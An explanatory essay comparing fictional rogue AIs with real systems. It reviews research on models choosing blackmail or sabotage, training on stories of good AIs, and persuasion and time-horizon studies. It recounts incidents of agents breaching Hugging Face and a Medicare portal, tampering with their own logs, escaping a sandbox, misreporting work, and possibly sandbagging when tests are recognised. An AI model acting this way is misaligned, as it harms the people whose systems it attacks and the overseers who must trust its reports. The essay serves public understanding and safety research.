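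Kutasov and colleagues suggest that the model treats the prompt as the start of a dramatic story and falls back on what it has learned about AI characters. They tested this by changing the AI's name in a scenario where it could sabotage cancer research. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved fairly often as Claude, but considerably more often under other, randomly chosen names. Safety training had apparently taught the model how Claude behaves but had less effect on its expectations of other AIs. The AI in the blackmail test was called Alex, so the name may have had the same effect there.

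They then tried to change those expectations with fiction. They took a model that had only been through pretraining and trained it on about 14 million tokens (words or parts of words) of stories about an AI that acts well. None of the stories was specifically about blackmail. After some ordinary training in conversation, this model misbehaved significantly less in the test scenarios than a model that hadn't been trained on the stories.

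The standard of good behaviour in the stories was *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), which sets out the values and conduct Anthropic wants Claude to have. An earlier version listed separate principles. The current one also explains Anthropic's reasons, because the company thinks a model needs them to exercise judgement in situations that nobody anticipated (Anthropic, *Claude's new constitution*). Kutasov and colleagues had Claude write many imitation blog posts, academic papers and podcast transcripts about the constitution. Training on a large set of these documents, with an emphasis on stories about good AIs, cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%.

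In about 12,000 of the stories, an AI shows what the researchers call good "mental health". It sets boundaries, copes with self-criticism and stays calm in difficult conversations, and the narration describes its thoughts. Adding these stories to the other documents reduced misbehaviour by a factor of 1.3 to 3. The researchers do not know whether the psychological theme mattered or whether any stories about a kind AI would have worked.

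A separate set of experiments compared good conduct with the reasons for it. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved in 22% of runs on average across three tests, which offered it the chance to blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame a person for a crime. The researchers trained it on about 10,000 examples of an assistant turning down similar temptations, and the rate fell only to 15%. When they used examples in which the assistant also reasoned about its values, the rate fell to about 3%. (The 65% figure comes from a different model and from the blackmail test alone, so the two sets of results cannot be compared directly.)

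The researchers got the same improvement with a much smaller set of conversations in which the user, not the AI, faces a dilemma. The user could reach a reasonable goal by breaking a rule and asks for advice, and the assistant gives a thoughtful answer. The researchers prefer this method because the conversations do not resemble the test. A model trained on near-copies of a test may pass it without behaving better anywhere else.

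That concern applies to Anthropic's own results. Anthropic reports that every Claude model since Claude Haiku 4.5 has had a perfect score on the blackmail test. But it trained Haiku 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5 on scenarios like those in the test, and Sonnet 4.5 still misbehaved much more often than later models in situations far from its training. Silicon Canals (2026), an online news site, points to a footnote in which Anthropic says that Sonnet 4.5's blackmail rate was below 1% but not zero, and that later models' pretraining data may have included descriptions of the test. Anthropic also says it cannot rule out harmful behaviour in situations it has not tested.

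### Was science fiction the cause?

Kutasov and colleagues showed that a model behaves worse under another name and that new stories and documents can improve its behavior. They did not train a model without the old stories to see whether the blackmail disappeared, so their statement that the model "most likely" learned its expectations of AIs from science fiction is a guess.

The success of the new stories does not confirm that guess. Stories about an honest AI might improve a model by teaching it honesty in general, whatever made it dishonest in the first place. The advice conversations also worked, even though they were not stories about AI.

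Similarly, the name test suggests that Claude's good behaviour is partly tied to the name, but it cannot show where the behaviour of "Alex" comes from. Human writing has many examples of people using a secret against a rival when they are about to lose their jobs. A model could learn blackmail from thrillers, court reports and office gossip, without any stories about machines like HAL.

The news coverage left out much of this uncertainty. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude learned to blackmail by reading stories about evil AI* (2026) states that Claude "did what the stories said it would do". It also says that Anthropic's remedy was a set of stories about AIs in situations like Alex's, although the stories were not specifically about such situations. Later, the article says that the explanation is plausible but may be incomplete. Ars Technica's *Anthropic blames dystopian sci-fi for training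 AI models to act “evil”* (2026) quotes the phrase "most likely", but its headline is less cautious.

Anthropic encouraged these headlines. Both outlets quote a statement in which the company traces the behaviour to "internet text that portrays AI as evil and interested in self-preservation". Internet text includes news, essays and forum arguments as well as science fiction, but a reader will naturally think of Skynet. Silicon Canals had also reported that science fiction was the proven cause, and corrected its article on 3 October 2026.

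Kitzinger's alibi argument applies here, because a company might blame novels for its product's behaviour. However, Kutasov and colleagues say the main failure was in Anthropic's own safety training, which had not covered agents. A model that has learned stories of robot rebellion can still be safe in this respect if later training teaches it not to act them out.

### Training models with and without writing about AI

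The missing experiment is to train the same model from the beginning on different sets of text. This is expensive, and Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) did it in *Alignment Pretraining* with models of 6.9 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), far smaller than the leading commercial systems. Training each one took about 20,000 hours of computing, equivalent to running one specialised chip for more than two years.

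They trained four versions. The first learned from ordinary web text. For the second, they used a list of terms to remove most writing about AI, along with unfavourable writing about other intelligent non-human beings, including characters such as HAL. This removed about 9% of the main training text, which they replaced with more of the rest. The other two versions learned from the ordinary text plus extra documents, equal to about 1% of the total, in which AIs faced high-stakes decisions and chose badly in one version and well in the other. Other language models wrote these documents, which included news articles, research papers, science fiction and film plots.

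The researchers then told each model that it was an AI assistant and gave it short scenarios with two possible actions. The bad action would always help an AI gain power, avoid shutdown or protect its goals. The researchers had written extra documents to match one group of scenarios, and held back another group to test whether any effect extended to scenarios the documents didn't cover.

| Training text | Bad choices, scenarios matched by the extra documents | Bad choices, other scenarios |
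|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Most writing about AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Ordinary text plus badly behaved AIs | 51% | 40% |
| Ordinary text plus well-behaved AIs | 9% | 6% |

The researchers controlled the text, so this is much better evidence than the name test that writing about AI affects how a model acts as an AI. But such writing is not the whole explanation, because removing most of it eliminated only about a third of the bad choices in the matched scenarios, and the model still chose badly in 31% of them.

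The effect of the bad examples is harder to interpret. A model that picked at random would choose badly half the time, so the 45% and 51% scores are both close to guessing. The extra bad examples also made no difference in the unmatched scenarios, so they seem to have taught the model particular bad choices rather than a general villainous character. The good examples did carry over to scenarios the documents had not covered, which is encouraging for developers.

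Tice and colleagues next trained all four models as assistants in the same way. With an added instruction to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model trained on examples of well-behaved AIs chose badly 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the one trained on ordinary text. Surprisingly, the model trained on extra examples of bad behaviour also did better than the one trained on ordinary text. The researchers suggest that bad behaviour may be easier to train out of a model that has learned to recognise it. In other runs, they added the bad examples only near the end of pretraining, and some of the harm then lasted.

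The experiment had models choose between two written options, which is much easier than running a company's email for an afternoon. The models were also too small for realistic work as agents. The researchers trained each version only once, so chance may account for some of the smaller differences. Extra examples of good behaviour did not prevent emergent misalignment, in which a model trained on a narrow kind of unsafe behaviour starts misbehaving in general.

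Their result doesn't settle the argument about science fiction either. The filter removed novels, news reports and technical papers about AI together, so nobody can tell how much of the improvement came from removing the fiction.

### Can warnings about AI teach the behaviour they describe?

Safety researchers trying to prevent treacherous AI have written some of the most detailed descriptions of it. A novelist may need only a sentence to say that the computer lied, while a safety researcher explains why a machine would lie, how it would recognise a test and what it would do after passing. Tice and colleagues list both fiction and technical writing on deceptive AI as possible sources of bad expectations.

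The worry is older than their experiment. *Alignment midtraining for animals* (2026) cites a 2024 post in which Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, asked in the title whether developers should remove discussion of misalignment from training data. It also cites a March 2025 essay by the researcher Alex Turner, who warned in his title that such data "might be poisoning our AI models". Tice and colleagues took the term "self-fulfilling misalignment" from Turner.

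Tice and colleagues took some of their test scenarios from this literature. In "AI 2027", the fictional system Agent-4 has to design its successor, and plans to make it loyal to Agent-4 instead of to the company. They gave this passage to Claude Opus 4.5, which turned it into a question where the model being tested must decide whether its successor will adopt the developers' goals or the tested model's own. A story written to alarm policymakers was thus used to test whether a model would act like Agent-4. The story is also on the internet, where developers may collect it for pretraining.

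This doesn't mean people should stop writing such things. Tice and colleagues found that adding good examples worked far better than removing the discussion of AI. In many of the good examples, the AI considers deceiving someone, explains why that would be wrong and decides against it. A model that has never seen examples of this choice may be less prepared for it. Kutasov and colleagues similarly found that examples with ethical reasoning worked better than simple refusals.

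Tice and colleagues would still remove some material, such as detailed discussions of how developers monitor a model's reasoning, which could help a model work out when people are watching. Published tests create a related problem because models may learn about them in pretraining. Kutasov and colleagues ran most of their experiments on models that had finished pretraining before Anthropic publicly described the blackmail test, so those models could not have learned about it. Researchers testing newer models can't easily be sure that their models haven't seen it.

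### Learning from human characters

Even if developers removed every fictional AI from the training data, the human villains would remain. *Story Imprinting* (2026) tests whether an assistant picks up habits from them. The researchers used fine-tuning, which means training a finished model further on a smaller collection of text, in this case short artificial stories in which one person advises another and no AI appears.

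In one experiment, researchers trained OpenAI's GPT-4.1 on 6,000 of these stories. In 100 of them, or fewer than 2%, the adviser is helpful until the other person insults them, and then gives subtly harmful advice in the same friendly tone. The researchers then tested the model in ordinary conversations on other subjects. It never gave harmful advice to polite users, but it did so in 16% of conversations with rude ones. A model trained only on the harmless stories did so in less than 1%.

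The researchers also tested which characters had the most influence, this time with Kimi-K2.6, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. They gave helpful and dismissive advisers different odd habits. In some datasets, when someone told them not to do something, helpful advisers started talking about bees and dismissive advisers about crows. Other datasets swapped the habits, in case one was easier to learn. After training, the assistant showed the helpful characters' habit about 50% of the time and the dismissive characters' habit about 10% of the time. When the researchers instructed it to be dismissive, the dismissive characters' habit became the more common one.

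The model had learned both habits, and its role determined which one it showed. That helps explain Kutasov and colleagues' name test. A model may learn to behave well as Claude but could still behave differently as an AI called Alex.

These results come from fine-tuning on repetitive stories. They may not carry over to pretraining on real novels, where vast amounts of other text surround any single pattern. If they do, the most obviously evil machines may not matter most. Skynet has little in common with a chatbot, but the courteous HAL is much closer to a modern assistant. So is a loyal human employee in a thriller who turns on the company after an insult, and a filter that looks for stories about AI would miss the story about the employee.

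## Are real AI systems like the superior minds in the stories?

HAL's apparent mistake alarms the astronauts in *2001* because no computer of its kind has ever made one. Fictional machines like HAL are better than people at almost everything. Many become superior suddenly, and most have a single mind that controls everything they do. Researchers have measured real AI systems closely enough to check each of these ideas separately.

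### Brilliant at some tasks, unreliable at others

On some tests, real systems look like HAL. In July 2025 Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, launched FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of research-level mathematics problems, and the best model solved about 5% of them. In September 2026 OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on a corrected version of the set, then solved the last problem that no model had solved, according to the Chinese outlet QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026). Epoch declared the test saturated, meaning its scores no longer separate better models from worse ones.

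ARC-AGI-3 is a set of small games that come without instructions, so the player has to work out the rules. People can solve all of them. When the ARC Prize Foundation released the test in March 2026, the best score by a leading model was about half a percent. In *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the foundation reports that on a single day in September, Astra scored 62.7% in the foundation's standard software and 99.9% in software that uses OpenAI's features for managing the model's working context. The score therefore depends on the surrounding software as well as the model.

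In late November 2026, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reported in *AI #196* that Anthropic's Claude and Levent Alpoge had proved the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers. The proof is in Lean, a language that lets a computer check that every step is valid, but people still have to confirm that the program states the right theorem. If the claim holds up, it is an extraordinary result. In the same newsletter, Mowshowitz calls AI systems "remarkably bad" at writing.

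METR, which investigated the attack on Hugging Face, measures AI agents by *time horizon*, the length of task an agent can complete at a given success rate. A task's length is the time it takes a skilled human. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that METR hired professionals to do more than a hundred tasks, mostly in programming, machine learning and computer security, and timed them. AI agents then tried the same tasks, and METR fitted a curve showing how the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model from early 2026, had a time horizon of at least 16 hours at a 50% success rate, but only about three hours at 80%. METR warns that its tasks cannot reliably measure time horizons above 16 hours.

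The curve also gives a rough idea of how short tasks would have to be for higher reliability. A success rate of 50% means odds of 1 to 1, and 80% means odds of 4 to 1. On METR's kind of curve, halving the length of a task always multiplies the odds of success by the same factor, about 1.8 for Mythos Preview. The model would then succeed 90% of the time (odds of 9 to 1) on tasks of just over an hour, and 99% of the time (odds of 99 to 1) on tasks of less than four minutes. This is an extrapolation, and METR does not publish a horizon for 99% because it would need many more short tasks to measure one. Still, a plan like Ava's or the Entity's depends on getting a long series of things right, and a system can solve very hard problems without being able to do that.

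Real work is also messier than METR's tasks, which are self-contained, clearly specified and automatically marked. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the science fiction novelist Ramez Naam compared METR's chart with figures from Google and OpenAI on how well agents do work assigned by the companies' own staff. He puts Mythos Preview's 80% horizon at four hours, but inside the companies he finds 80% success only on tasks of about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI, even after adjusting OpenAI's figure upwards to allow for vague instructions and faulty tools.

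Part of this gap arises because the professionals METR timed were new to each project. They took longer than someone who already knew it, which makes the horizons look longer. The company figures are also biased, because staff choose which tasks to delegate. The success rate understates agents' improvement if staff hand over harder tasks as agents improve, and overstates it if they learn to delegate only what agents can do.

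The results also vary widely with the kind of work. According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (November 2026), agents working alone succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring a model's training, but only 25% of those that involved writing the code that runs finished models. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (2026), Kelly Hong tried six models on tasks from Epoch's own work. None met the standard Epoch expects of an employee, not even the two that lead its index of AI capabilities.

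Agents have the most trouble where success is a matter of judgement. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026), Kirgis and colleagues gave agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 research questions from two unpublished AI papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the papers' original authors rejected both results. Two cases are few, and people may be hard to please when judging someone else's answer to their own question. METR has since found something similar. For its November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), METR asked models to design new evaluations. Its staff did not consider a single one useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

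Training on tasks that a program can check works well for mathematics and code. Training a model to choose a research direction is much harder, because it may take months to learn whether a choice was good. This makes the abilities of real systems uneven, unlike those of a fictional machine that is superior at everything.

Some of the gaps are closing quickly. OpenAI's agents completed 23% of two-to-four-hour research tasks in March 2026 and 46% in October. The company's researchers still credit people with most of the main ideas behind its recent models. But Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan* (2026) reports that some researchers who worked on the early training of GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November, had developed ideas in conversation with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. One researcher had no confidence that people would keep their advantage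 in ideas for long.

### No single day of awakening

In *Terminator 2*, Skynet becomes self-aware on a particular day. Measurements of real systems show no such sudden change. In *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026), METR estimated that GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, had a 50% time horizon of 3.5 minutes. Three years after that release, Mythos Preview had reached at least 16 hours. That is about eight doublings, or one every four and a half months.

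Epoch's Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one score, shows a similar trend. It has risen by about 14 points a year since late 2024, and OpenAI's own version has risen by 16.4 points a year since August 2025, according to the Russian news report *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026). Naam notes that about five points corresponded to a doubling of the 80% time horizon among the models METR tested. At 14 points a year, the horizon would double every 4.3 months, close to the rate METR measured directly.

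The doubling time seems more reliable than any single horizon. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, repeated METR's analysis but allowed for uncertainty about how long people take. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, whereas a systematic error in the human times could make the horizons 2.3 times too long or too short. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, adds that going from three minutes to 30 is much easier for an AI system than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. A steady doubling time may therefore hide changes in how fast the underlying ability is growing.

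The rise may also be speeding up. Between August and October 2026, METR researchers worked inside Anthropic to find out how much AI is accelerating AI research. They concluded that test scores for Anthropic's models had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they had before (The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*). They attributed roughly 80% of the acceleration to the use of AI. People still controlled the research, and AI mainly assisted them.

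The evidence has serious limits. Anthropic redacted most of what METR considered most useful, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), and METR thinks the true speed-up could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3. The scores also come from tasks that are easy to check, so they may exaggerate the improvement. The cause is also disputed. METR is confident that faster growth in computing power for training does not explain the acceleration, but Naam cites two economists, Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who think faster growth in spending and other inputs accounts for much of it.

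The report nevertheless alarmed people who already feared Good's intelligence explosion. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) quotes Daniel Kokotajlo, lead author of "AI 2027", as writing that the explosion "will be happening in 2027 after all". Most people who worry about such risks still expect them to be a few years away, and many of their premises are disputed. METR saw no strong sign of a bottleneck that would halt progress over the next 12 months, but said it was not confident.

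A gradual rise can also look sudden from outside. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz concedes that Mythos can look like a one-off jump if you consider only the public models. When he includes the more powerful models that Anthropic has not released, he sees a continuing acceleration. If a company keeps its best models private for long enough, their release could seem to the public like the day Skynet wakes up, even though the company's engineers had watched the scores climb for months.

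### Many copies instead of one mind

Nomad, HAL and the Entity each have a single mind, but a company can run thousands of copies of a language model at once. The trained model is a large file of numbers that can be loaded onto many computers. Each copy works on its own conversation or task and has no information about what the others are doing unless software passes messages between them, as it did for the agents that attacked Hugging Face.

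Many researchers at OpenAI already work with several AI agents at once. By mid-October 2026, more than two-thirds of its researchers had run at least four agents at the same time, and over 10% had run at least 16. A typical researcher's agents did the equivalent of 5.7 eight-hour days of continuous work every day. There are also many different models. TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026) lists eight that Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and Alibaba released within ten days, and even in Anthropic's own tests, its new flagship scored below a Google model on one benchmark.

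Running many copies of an AI agent makes up for some of its unreliability, but less than one might expect, because the copies often fail on the same tasks. If an agent had an even chance of completing a task and each attempt were independent, at least one of five copies would succeed 97% of the time. On tasks of about two hours, METR found that GPT-5 succeeded every time on roughly a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If each copy has an even chance on the mixed tasks, five copies would solve about two-thirds of the whole set. Someone also has to recognise which attempt was right.

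Copies of a model share its faults, so a trick that works on one will often work on the others. In that limited sense, the stories are right to treat the machine as one opponent. They are also partly right to give it a single weak point, because a company that runs a model on its own computers can stop every copy on them. All eight models on TecAdmin's list run this way. Nobody can stop every copy of a model that its developer has published for anyone to download.

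### Persuasion

Ava wins in *Ex Machina* because she is persuasive, and real AI systems come closest to the fictional ones in persuasion. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), a preprint that first appeared in June 2026, reports four experiments on this ability run by the University of Oxford and the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI).

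In three of the experiments, people rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100. They then exchanged text messages, usually for about 14 minutes, with an AI system or a person who tried to change their mind, and rated the proposal again. From the change in their ratings, the researchers subtracted the change in a comparison group that had chatted with an AI about something unrelated to politics. They paid the human persuaders well, with prizes of up to £1,000 for the best in most groups.

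| Human persuaders | Points by which they shifted opinion | AI's additional lead |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters, including four world champions | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| The same debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |

The debaters had several advantages. They chose the proposals, and the researchers paid them to study the issues for about eight hours beforehand. Later, 43 of the 56 came back for two four-hour sessions with a tool that let them practise against the AI and see what it would have written at any point in their old conversations. This coaching narrowed the gap but did not close it. No individual persuader's estimated persuasiveness was above the AI's average.

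The AI's advantage came from quantity. It wrote about 294 words per message and began replying in under a second, while the debaters wrote 54 words and took a minute and a half. When the researchers held the AI to human length and speed, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared, and the number of checkable factual claims it made per conversation fell from about 37 to about 12. The total number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate ones, and people could barely tell when their partner's claims were false.

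In the last experiment, people could give any part of a real £1 bonus to Save the Children after a conversation with Claude Opus 4.6 or a professional fundraiser. Compared with the control group, the AI raised donations by 21.3 pence per person, more than three times the fundraisers' 6.6 pence.

Most of the effect had worn off when the researchers contacted people again five to ten months later. The shift the AI had produced in policy opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable, and the effect on donations had vanished. The participants were also paid volunteers talking to strangers by text, and experienced negotiators might have done better than debaters.

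Caleb took a much bigger risk to help Ava than the people whom Hackenburg and colleagues asked to reconsider a policy or give up part of a pound. The researchers' results do suggest that people could defend themselves by making the machine write short messages and wait before sending them, which the films seldom consider.

### Chess, Go and beating a stronger player

Kirk's paradoxes would not stop a language model, which can respond to the liar paradox by discussing it. Real systems have other weaknesses, and board games provide the best record of people trying to exploit them.

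Garry Kasparov, the world chess champion, beat IBM's Deep Blue 4–2 in 1996 and lost the rematch in May 1997 by 3½ to 2½. Deep Blue could examine about 200 million positions a second. Kasparov knew he could not match that, so he played unusual openings to make the machine's library of prepared moves useless. In the second game of the rematch, he resigned in a position that analysts later showed he could have drawn. The statistician Nate Silver reports in *The Signal and the Noise* (2012) that a bug caused a puzzling move by Deep Blue in the first game, which Kasparov took as a sign of superior intelligence. A person can lose by overestimating a machine, as well as by underestimating it as the astronauts in *2001* do with HAL.

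AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol 4–1 in 2016. Lee won the fourth game with a move that AlphaGo had rated as extremely unlikely for a human player, and AlphaGo's estimated chance of winning did not drop until several moves later. Lee had found a weakness under pressure, but AlphaGo's developers kept improving it, and in 2017 a later version beat Ke Jie, then the world's top-ranked player, 3–0. When Lee retired in 2019, he said that AI was an entity that could not be defeated.

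In February 2023 an American amateur, Kellin Pelrine, won 14 out of 15 games against KataGo, one of the strongest publicly available Go programs, without a computer's help during play. He had learned his method from an attacking program that a research team had trained by having it play KataGo more than a million times. The program found that it could lure KataGo into building a large ring of stones, and that KataGo would misjudge the ring's safety until it was too late to save it. The attacking program was not good at Go in general, and ordinary amateurs could beat it.

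The Elo system, the usual way of rating players, could not have predicted this. Under its formula, a player rated *d* points below an opponent can expect to score 1/(1 + 10^(*d*/400)) of the available points, or about 1% at a gap of 800 points. The formula treats strength as a single number, which works well when both players are simply trying to play good moves but fails when one knows a type of position that the other consistently misjudges. A system with superior average performance, in a game or on a benchmark, can still have blind spots.

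KataGo's developers and the researchers have tried to repair the weakness. In 2024 some of the same team tested three defences. They trained the program on examples of the dangerous positions, trained it repeatedly against new attackers, and gave it a different internal design. Some of these defences stopped the known attacks, but a newly trained attacker beat every version, usually with a variation of the same trick.

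So people can outwit a stronger machine, but Pelrine had advantages that Forbin and Hunt did not. The researchers could play KataGo as often as they liked and lose without consequences, and it did not learn from one game to the next. A Colossus that people had to beat at the first attempt, and that changed its play after every attempt, would have been a much harder opponent. An AI system could also use the same method against people, and by practising on millions of conversations it might find blind spots that no debating champion has noticed.

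## Does overseeing real AI resemble a battle of wits?

The people who found KataGo's blind spot were trying to beat it. Most people who oversee AI systems do more routine work. They decide what a system may use, test it, watch it, investigate accidents and sometimes stop it. Some of this work resembles a contest with a clever opponent, though researchers disagree about how much.

### How developers oversee an AI system

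Oversight starts in training, because a model can learn to cheat if cheating earns a high score. In *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), OpenAI promises more scoring rules that are based on how a model completed a task and that reward it for stopping when the task is impossible.

Before releasing a model, a developer tests what it can do and how it behaves, and sometimes lets outsiders test it. The developer also limits what the model can reach by running its commands in a sandbox (an isolated computer in the cloud) and often by cutting off the internet. While the model works, monitoring software, often another AI model, checks the model's actions and written reasoning and alerts staff to anything suspicious.

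These measures can fail and still be useful. On 20 September 2026, an OpenAI model that should have been training offline got around its restrictions and reached a public chatbot. According to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*, monitoring alerted staff after 15 minutes, and they stopped the training run about two and a half hours later. OpenAI then paused training, testing and tool use for its most capable models. During the pause, it had teams of AI agents try to break out of its restricted environments, fixed the flaws they found, and resumed training on 1 October (The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026)).

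In *2001*, Bowman has to reach HAL's memory centre alone and dismantle it by hand. OpenAI now has a rule that whoever answers one of its most severe alerts should pause the work unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. They don't need to work out what the model is planning first.

Secrecy also works differently. HAL reads the astronauts' lips, but at OpenAI people and their software read what the model writes to itself. In July some of the agents attacking Hugging Face wrote openly that what they were doing was probably unauthorised. Such admissions would let overseers catch a machine early, provided somebody was reading them.

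Outsiders check some of this work. In a pilot review earlier in 2026, METR and Redwood Research found several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI says it has fixed all those that affected its production safeguards, but as of October the reviewers had not verified this. OpenAI has also told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents.

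### The attack on Hugging Face

OpenAI was measuring how well its models could attack software, so it ran them without the safeguards it applies to its public products. Its models had never solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and some of those may have no solution. But the agents rarely gave up. Agents that were supposed to work separately found a way to leave one another messages, and 93% of the tasks they discussed were among those 198 unsolved ones.

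METR and Redwood Research counted about 1,200 agents on this improvised message board between 7 and 13 July, about 700 of which joined the attack. Greenblatt (2026) reports in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that the agents found a way to produce the answer to any task within about four hours. They kept going because they had read a paper about the test and reasoned that the automatic scorer would reject an answer obtained by cheating. Most of those that attacked Hugging Face did so to learn how the scorer worked. OpenAI's version of the scorer did not check for cheating, so the attack did not raise their scores.

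If this was a battle of wits, the agents' opponent was a program that marks tests. Greenblatt writes that they "only rarely seemed motivated to deceive humans". But they did try to tamper with the records of their own actions, and altered records would have misled anyone who relied on them, whether or not the agents meant to deceive people.

The setup was faulty because it combined impossible tasks, a very large allowance of computing for reasoning, and few safeguards. OpenAI later found that the software and instructions it uses for ChatGPT could make its models more than 100 times less likely to compromise infrastructure during this test. That reduction matters when so many agents run at once. Suppose, for illustration, that one agent in 1,000 would start such an attack and that each acts independently. Among 1,200 agents, the chance that at least one starts an attack is about 70%. If the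 rate falls to one in 100,000, the chance is about 1%. In July a few agents were enough to start the attack, because the others could read their messages and join in.

The models had also learned some of this behaviour in training. OpenAI reviewed a training run that had contributed to the main model involved and found that agents had increasingly searched for hidden files and probed the limits of their tools. The training had rewarded some of these attempts.

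OpenAI could have stopped all this much earlier. In late May an internal team saw an agent using a message board and reaching the internet without permission. In early July the agents overloaded a shared service and caused an outage, but the people leading the response did not know about the message board. They rebuilt the service, which happened to erase the board, and restarted the tests. By 8 July the agents had built another. OpenAI monitored written reasoning in many of its training runs but not in these tests. The company estimates that its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents got into Hugging Face.

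Hugging Face announced the intrusion on 16 July, without knowing who was responsible. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, reports that OpenAI contacted the company the next day as a customer, to ask whether its own data was affected. OpenAI found out on 20 July that its own agents were the attackers. It could have switched them off at any time, but nobody with the authority to do it knew that they should. That makes the attack an institutional failure more than a contest, although the agents' persistence made the failure far more damaging.

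### The Medicare portal

In June an OpenAI agent assigned to research medical spending broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, and retrieved non-public files. OpenAI says it found no evidence that the agent had accessed patient records. In Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*, the prime minister, Anthony Albanese, says the agent "didn't accept 'no' for an answer". His deputy, Richard Marles, calls the impact "relatively minor".

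The intrusion happened between about four and five in the morning on 19 June, Australian time. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* follows what came next through emails and text messages that the government released in November:

- **12 August:** By this date, 54 days after the breach, OpenAI's security team had recorded it during a review of billions of past runs.
- **10 September:** OpenAI emailed an address that the agency running Medicare keeps for security tips from the public.
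- **11 September:** Staff found the email during a daily check of the inbox.
- **15 September:** They confirmed the weakness, rated the incident "low" in impact and took the portal offline.
- **19 September:** The prime minister's office heard about it, nine days after the email.

The agent's cunning does not explain any of these delays. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, told a parliamentary hearing that the breach was "not super-sophisticated" and agreed that Australia might never have discovered it without the email (Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*). Albanese wants investigators to find out why the government's own systems missed it. Kwon said OpenAI had held back because it wanted to understand the facts first. He also said staff had treated the breach as a technical matter and looked for technical people to tell (KBC's *OpenAI admits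 response to Australian government hacks 'not good enough'*).

Both organisations therefore failed to notice an intrusion that nobody was trying very hard to hide, and one of them failed to report it promptly. The setup was also faulty, since the portal was outdated and the agent ran without the safeguards of OpenAI's public models. OpenAI has since added alarms that go off if a model misuses the internet during training. When the company found another breach, of a New South Wales government system, it told the state within 48 hours.

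### The model that OpenAI held back

On 28 September OpenAI said it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. In *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, Rai (2026) quotes Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, saying the model "didn't quite meet the bar in terms of staying within scope and authorisation". It sometimes carried on without asking permission and did not always tell users accurately what it had done.

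The model had also improved on earlier ones by stopping less often before a hard task was finished, according to Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch*. An agent that keeps trying when something blocks it is more useful, but it will sometimes push past a block that a person put there on purpose. The agents that attacked Hugging Face and the Medicare portal had the same fault. Developers have to teach a model to tell an obstacle from a prohibition, which is difficult and has little to do with defeating an enemy.

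The press reports describe the model's inaccurate accounts of its work as deceptive. A model that has learned to report success could give a false account without a hidden plan, though a reader who has seen *Ex Machina* will imagine one. Either way, false accounts do harm, because a user who cannot trust an agent's account of its work has to check everything.

This is the closest of the three events to a success. Pre-release tests found a problem, and the company gave up a launch date because of it. But OpenAI itself designed the tests, judged the results and made the decision. Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior* reports that Florida's attorney general has asked a state court to stop OpenAI from training new models without independent oversight.

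### Where the adversarial picture fits

Some of the evidence does look like a contest. A film villain behaves well while people are watching, and a model with evaluation awareness, meaning it recognizes that it is being tested, could do the same. *Evaluation Awareness*, from the policy institute IAPS, explains that a model might do badly on purpose in a test of ability if showing a dangerous skill could lead to restrictions. It might also behave better in a test of conduct than it would in use.

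Recognising a test does no harm unless the model then acts differently. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the testing organisation Apollo Research, describes an experiment on this in *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*. Researchers removed passages from a model's written reasoning where it had noted that it might be in a test, and the model then behaved covertly more often. When they added such passages to reasoning that lacked them, it behaved covertly less often. The effect was clear but incomplete, and Hobbhahn does not know why.

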